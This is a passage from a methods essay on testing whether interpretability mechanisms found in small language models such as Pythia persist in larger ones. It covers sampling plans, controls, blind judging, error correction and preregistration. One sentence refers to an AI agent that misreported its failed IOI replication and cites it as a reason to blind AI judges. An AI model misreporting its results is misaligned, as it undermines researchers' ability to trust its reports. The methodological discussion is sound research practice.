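Researchers would identify half of the mechanisms in the small model and look for them in the large one, then do the reverse for the other half. The first half would measure forward persistence, the share of the small model's mechanisms that also appear in the large model. The second would measure backward coverage, the share of the large model's mechanisms that also appear in the small one.

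Gordon and colleagues did something close to the forward half when they took the clusters from Pythia-14M and checked whether the same predictions still belonged together in larger models. In every model from 31M to 1.4B, the clusters were much better separated from other predictions than random sets were. This suggests that the larger models respond to the same patterns in text, but it doesn't show that they process them in the same way.

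Gordon and colleagues also clustered the larger models and found between 241 and 358 clusters in each. Checking those clusters in Pythia-14M would be a natural backward test. These numbers shouldn't be read as counts of mechanisms, because it would be odd if larger models had fewer mechanisms than the 14M one. Gordon and colleagues suggest that noisier measurements may partly explain the lower counts.

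Each search can have one of three outcomes:

- **Found.** The second model shows the behaviour and uses the mechanism.
- **Not found.** The second model shows the behaviour, but the search doesn't find the mechanism.
- **Behaviour absent.** The second model doesn't show the behaviour, so there is nothing to compare.

The third outcome needs its own category, because counting it as a failure confuses missing abilities with different mechanisms, and leaving it out hides much of what is new in the large model. *BehaviorBox* (2025) presents a tool that automatically finds kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. This tool could help find more of these cases.

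One training run per model size isn't enough to tell whether a behaviour is absent at that size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 random ways and trained each version further on the same mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some versions learned to give valid answers and others scored close to zero, with few in between. The 1.5B versions consistently reached at least chance level. With one run of each size, a researcher could have concluded that only the larger model can learn the format. These models were only partly reset, but they found similar splits in small models trained from scratch on addition and counting.

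If researchers cannot identify the mechanism in the first model, they should record the case as unidentified. Replacing it with an easier one would bring back the selection bias that the sampling frame was meant to remove.

### A small sampling plan

Suppose a study compares Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M, using different seeds. For each model, researchers collect 10,000 confident predictions from ordinary text, including those that rely on induction. After clustering and splitting, each model has a list of 200 mechanisms. The 40 most common account for 80% of the predictions, and the other 160 for the remaining 20%.

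From each model's list, the researchers pick 10 common and 10 rare mechanisms at random and search for them in the other model. Assume, optimistically, that they can identify all 40 in the first place. The results, which are made up, are:

| First identified in | Group | Found | Not found | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | Common | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 160M | Rare | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 410M | Common | 8 | 1 | 1 |
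| 410M | Rare | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The search found 15 of the 20 mechanisms from the 160M model, but 75% isn't the right estimate, because the sample contains too many common mechanisms for one target and too few for the other. The researchers have to weight the two groups:

forward, by mechanism: (40 × 90% + 160 × 60%) / 200 = 66%

forward, by use: 80% × 90% + 20% × 60% = 84%

The second line assumes that mechanisms within a group are about equally common. Doing the same for the other direction, with and without the behaviours that only one model shows, gives:

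| Rate | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| By mechanism, all behaviours | 66% | 48% |
| By mechanism, shared behaviours only | 72% | 73% |
| By use, all behaviours | 84% | 72% |
| By use, shared behaviours only | 86% | 86% |

The same 40 searches give rates from 48% to 86%. Almost all of the difference between the two directions in this example comes from behaviours that the 410M model has and the 160M model lacks. When both models show a behaviour, they are about equally likely to share the mechanism whichever model the search starts from.

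The seed baseline takes another 40 searches, each looking for one mechanism in a second model of the same size as the original. Suppose these find 9 of the 10 common and 7 of the 10 rare mechanisms from the 160M model, and 9 common and 8 rare ones from the 410M. Counted by mechanism, the baselines are 74% and 82%. The size effect is then 8 percentage points forward (74 − 66) and 34 backward (82 − 48). With only ten mechanisms in each group, the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance, so a real study would need a larger sample.

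## Measuring persistence and fixing the analysis in advance

The sampling plan for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M took every search result at face value. In practice, a search can miss a mechanism that the second model has, or report one that it lacks. Two numbers describe how often a transfer test gets the answer right:

sensitivity = (real matches that the test finds) / (all real matches)

specificity = (real non-matches that the test rejects) / (all real non-matches)

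Researchers can't calculate either number from the models they are studying, because they don't know which matches are real. They need controls, which are cases with a known answer.

### Planted mechanisms as positive controls

The surest way to know a model's mechanism is to build it in. A tool called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows which components carry out each step. But most of the weights in these models are zero, and a search for mechanisms that works on them might fail on a model trained on data.

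Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built more realistic controls by training transformers to follow chosen circuits. During training, they repeatedly replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different input. The output had to change as the original program's would if the component belonged to the circuit, and stay the same otherwise. The collection has 86 small models, 85 with circuits from Tracr programs and one with a simplified IOI circuit.

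Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC recovered the planted connections significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG, which is reassuring for the many persistence studies that use EAP-IG. But this result doesn't measure sensitivity, because they scored how well each method ranks connections across all possible cutoffs. Researchers planning a persistence study need to know how often their test succeeds at the one cutoff they will use.

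The models are also tiny and do one task each. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will also fail on large language models. But a method that works on them may still fail on large language models, so the sensitivity measured on these models probably overstates the sensitivity on large ones. Because a transfer test compares two models, a proper positive control needs the same program in a small transformer and a larger one. Researchers could use the same training method to make such pairs.

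### Random and mismatched networks as negative controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. It recommends running the whole analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism, such as copies of the model with random weights, and calculating

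p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The paper tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something about the input from a model's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

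The paper also used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The model's input embeddings, which no layer had processed, already explained about 45% of the variation. The last layer of the trained model did significantly better than the last layer of randomised copies, which explained about 38%. So the model learns something about geography, but much of the signal comes from the words themselves. A researcher who compared probes in a small and a large model against guessing could easily mistake this signal for a mechanism that persists.

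Random networks are fairly easy to reject, though. A network with random weights can't do IOI, so a test could reject all of them and still confuse two trained models that do IOI in different ways. A persistence study needs several kinds of negative control:

| Negative control | What a false match would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, random weights | The score comes from the architecture or the input |
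| Trained embeddings, random layers | The information was already in the embeddings |
| The second model's mechanism for another task | The test picks up machinery that many tasks share |
| Models with different planted programs for one task | The test only detects that both models can do the task |

The last kind is the hardest to reject and the most relevant to persistence. Sun and Toneva's hard-coded sorting and counting networks would be a good start.

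*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes how a search can miss a real match. Suppose a model copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces this behaviour perfectly, and so does one with only B. If a search returns A in the small model and B in the large one, researchers could record a failure even though the two models work identically. Intervening on single components solves the problem in this case. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the circuit with only B can't explain. Some of the positive controls should therefore contain duplicate pathways.

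### Testing circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used both planted and random circuits as controls. They tested two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models: IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and induction and docstring completion (predicting the next variable name in a description of some code) in smaller transformers. They asked three strict questions about each:

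- Does the circuit do the task as well as the whole model?
- Does removing the circuit also remove all the information relevant to the task?
- Is every connection in the circuit necessary?

To answer the last question, they needed to know how much effect removing an unnecessary connection has. They added random paths to the circuit, removed a connection from one of these paths each time, and measured the change. They counted one of the circuit's own connections as unnecessary if removing it had no more effect than this.

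The planted circuits behaved as expected. Of the other four, the induction circuit passed two of the tests, the docstring circuit passed one, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in the IOI circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Still, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model.

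A researcher who looks for every part of the IOI circuit in a larger model could record failures to persist for parts that GPT-2 small never needed. It's better to trim the circuit in GPT-2 small first.

The first two tests can also pass a poor circuit. A circuit passes if the test detects no difference from the ideal, and with too few prompts the test can miss a real difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this happens. A persistence study would make the same mistake if it called two mechanisms the same because it found no significant difference between them. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice (Patra and Jha, 2026), describes the usual remedy, an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large.

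### Judging sameness blind

Even with good scores, someone often has to decide whether two mechanisms are similar enough. It's hard to be impartial about a mechanism you have spent months on, so analysts should judge pairs without knowing which are real. An organiser can mix the real pairs with planted matches and mismatches, put them all in the same format and remove the models' names. The organiser should also convert layer numbers to relative depths, because a layer number can reveal a model's size, as when a head in layer 20 rules out a 12-layer model.

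The analysts' verdicts on the controls then give the sensitivity and specificity of the whole procedure, including the analysts' judgement. Controls that test only the software would not detect the analysts' mistakes.

Two analysts should rate each pair separately, because written rules don't guarantee agreement. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, had two people independently code 30 interpretability papers using the same rules. They agreed on what kind of causal claim the abstract made for 80% of papers, but on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57%. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.56 and 0.26 respectively, where 1 is perfect. The coders worked mainly from titles and abstracts, so judging circuits could be easier or harder. Researchers can find out by testing their rules on pairs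 they won't use in the study before it starts.

The agent that misreported its failed IOI replication shows that blinding is just as important when the judge is an AI system. An AI judge should see the scores and diagrams but not the task's name.

Researchers who can't arrange full blinding can still fix their interpretation before the decisive experiment. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues labelled and grouped the model's features before measuring the effects of intervening on them.

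### Correcting the rate for known errors

The apparent persistence rate, which is the share of tests that report a match, includes real matches that the test found and false ones that it should have rejected:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

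Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If 62% of transfer tests report a match, and the controls give a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the true rate is 0.52/0.70, or about 74%. At that rate, 1,000 tests would include 743 real matches. The tests would detect 594 of these and wrongly report 26 of the 257 non-matches as matches, for a total of 620 reported matches, or 62%.

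The correction depends heavily on whether the controls resemble the real pairs. The same 62% implies a true rate of 87% if the sensitivity is 0.70, but 65% if it is 0.90. In this example, an apparent rate of 85% would give a true rate of 107%, which is impossible and therefore a useful warning. It could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the controls were harder than the real pairs.

Sensitivity may also fall as models grow, since circuit searches get noisier. If the true rate is 74% at every size but sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.60 for the largest models, the apparent rate falls from 62% to 47%. Each target model size therefore needs its own controls.

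### Why 300 tests are not 300 pieces of evidence

Suppose the 62% comes from 60 behaviours, each tested on the same five pairs of models. These 300 tests aren't independent, because a mechanism that persists in one pair probably persists in others. The earlier formula for the effective number of tests divides by the design effect, which is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 if tests of the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 tests therefore count as about 100 independent ones. After correction for errors, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 61% to 88%.

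That interval is still too narrow. Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a limited number of controls, but the calculation treats them as exact. It also leaves out clustering by model. All 60 behaviours are tested on the same five pairs, so anything odd about one pair affects 60 tests. Even a correlation of 0.05 between tests on the same pair adds 59 × 0.05, or 2.95, to the design effect.

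| What the calculation allows for | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Nothing (300 independent tests) | 66% to 82% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within a behaviour | 61% to 88% |
| Also a correlation of 0.05 within a pair of models | 55% to 93% |
| Also error rates from 50 positive and 50 negative controls | 52% to 97% |

These are rough calculations with assumed correlations, and five pairs are too few to estimate the variation between pairs well. But the calculations show that a study of this size might barely establish that most mechanisms persist.

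Running more tests on the same behaviours helps little. If we account only for the correlation within behaviours, testing 60 behaviours on 20 pairs each would take 1,200 tests but be equivalent to only 114 independent tests. Spreading the original 300 tests over 150 behaviours, with two pairs each, would be equivalent to 200. Assigning different behaviours to different pairs would also keep any one pair from dominating the result.

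### Inconclusive results and bounds

Some tests won't give a clear answer. The score may fall in a range where the positive and negative controls overlap, the two analysts may disagree, or nobody may be able to work out the mechanism in the source model. Counting these cases as failures makes persistence look too low. Dropping them amounts to assuming that their mechanisms persist at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful if the hardest mechanisms to trace are also the least likely to recur.

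As with unclear cases in published papers, it's safer to record inconclusive tests as a third outcome and report a range. Suppose 240 of the 300 tests are conclusive, and the corrected persistence rate among them is 74%. If none of the other 60 mechanisms persist, the overall rate is 0.8 × 74%, or 59%. If they all do, it's 79%. With this approach, the sensitivity and specificity used in the correction must come only from controls that had clear results, and the study should report the share of controls that were inconclusive.

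The inconclusive group could be very large. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to individual prompts, and estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For this reason, they call the examples in their paper a biased sample. If a persistence study got conclusive results for only a quarter of its cases, and the mechanism persisted in 74% of those, the overall persistence rate could be anywhere from 19% to 94%.

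That quarter is an informal estimate for one method and one model. It also concerns explaining a prompt from scratch, which is harder than checking for a known mechanism, as a transfer test does. But even a narrow question can be hard to answer. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or their tools had missed the features.

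Researchers can narrow the bounds by studying a random subset of the inconclusive cases much more closely. Suppose they pick 20 of the 60, spend a week on each, and find that half persist. The best estimate for all 300 is then 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 50%, or 69%. Choosing the 20 that look easiest would make this estimate unreliable, because they may not resemble the other 40.

### Preregistration and Registered Reports

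A researcher who can choose between three search methods, three kinds of ablation, four thresholds, two component sizes and three criteria for counting mechanisms as the same has 216 ways to run the same study. Because the results of circuit searches vary so much with their settings, some of these will give a high persistence rate by luck.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter in a related field. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models with similar results and presented them as a robustness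 check.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect the data. With a Registered Report, reviewers also assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish the paper before anyone knows the results, so it can't reject the paper for a null result.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. They suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives in Registered Reports plausibly explain part of the difference.

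This is an observational comparison, so it can't show how much of the gap the format caused. Researchers choose when to use it, and may prefer it for risky hypotheses or replications of findings they doubt. The size of the gap also suggests that it has several causes. If unreported failures explained all of it, k in the file-drawer formula would have to be about 30, roughly ten times the ratio that Franco and colleagues measured directly.

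Preregistration alone may do less to reduce publication bias than a Registered Report, since a journal can still reject a null result and researchers can still decide not to submit it. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered work reported smaller effects and more null results, but not every comparison in psychology has found these differences.

Neither practice is common in AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI venues don't require preregistration, and that the preregistration workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 drew few submissions compared with the main conference. For now, a persistence study would probably have to use a general public registry.

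### What to register

Vaccaro offers a template for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents. Much of it carries over to persistence studies, including the exact version of every model, the number of settings already tried, and a commitment to report every model on the list. A registration for the Pythia study might include:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of Pythia-160M's mechanisms that also operate in Pythia-410M, counted by mechanism |
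| Sampling frame | The text, the clustering code and the rule for drawing behaviours |
| Criterion | The same steps in the same order, confirmed by interventions in both models |
| Thresholds | One score for "found", a lower one for "not found", and "inconclusive" between them |
| Controls | 50 matches and 50 mismatches, mixed with the real pairs |
| Exclusions | Only crashed runs; if the second model lacks a behaviour, the case stays in its own category |
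| Analysis | Code for the error correction, the clustering and the bounds |
| Stopping rule | 60 behaviours, with no additions after the first result |
| Earlier work | Every model, behaviour and setting tried so far |
| Reporting | The outcome for every pair, including abandoned ones |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Patra and Jha simulated studies of a nonexistent effect in which researchers checked the data up to 100 times and stopped if they saw a significant result. This produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies instead of the intended 5%. A persistence study that adds behaviours until the rate is convincingly above 50% has the same problem.

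The promise to report every pair also has a statistical purpose. If researchers report a 95% interval only when the result is favourable, it is no longer guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time. If they choose the five most favourable pairs from twelve, no correction based on those five alone can recover the rate for all twelve.

A plan can still allow for surprises if it states in advance how the researchers will respond to them. For example, they might commit to doubling the number of prompts before testing any real pair if the search finds fewer than 70% of the planted mechanisms. Vaccaro's template permits such staged plans, as well as later changes that the paper discloses and justifies.

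### Objections

Many interpretability researchers will object that they need freedom to explore. Lindsey and colleagues describe the field as still looking for the right abstractions, and many good findings began when someone noticed something odd. A criterion for deciding whether two mechanisms are the same that seems sensible today might look naive in a year.

This is a good reason not to demand preregistration for all interpretability work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its proposals, and Vaccaro asks only that authors label it as exploratory. But a persistence rate is an estimate that other people will use, and one project can include both exploratory and preregistered work. Researchers could explore 20 behaviours, choose a criterion, register it, and then apply it to 60 behaviours they haven't looked at. If they later think of a better criterion,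 they can report the results from both and say which criterion they registered.

The drawback of registering an analysis in advance is that it may turn out to be poor, and the researchers still have to report it. Trying it on the controls first should catch the worst problems.

Some economists who run experiments on language models doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can repeat it. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and publish one. Sharing the code lets others reproduce the published version, but not see the unpublished ones. The same reasoning applies to small-model interpretability, where many tests are nearly as cheap.

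A more difficult objection is that researchers can run the study first and register it afterwards. The Pythia models have been public since 2023, so a registration can't prove that nobody had already looked at the results. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose pilot work and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data, which makes cheating riskier but still relies on them to be honest.

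Persistence studies can guard better against selection if part of the data doesn't exist when researchers register their analysis. For example, researchers can register the code and the full list of behaviours, then draw the sample using a public random number from a later date. This prevents anyone from picking favourable behaviours, but someone who had secretly tested the whole list could still have chosen a favourable criterion.

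Training new seeds after registration guards against both. Researchers can't have searched a model that didn't exist when they registered the analysis, though results from earlier seeds would still give them some idea of what to expect. This is practical at the size of Pythia-160M but not at 12 billion parameters. For large models, researchers could register the analysis before a new open model is released, then run it on that model.
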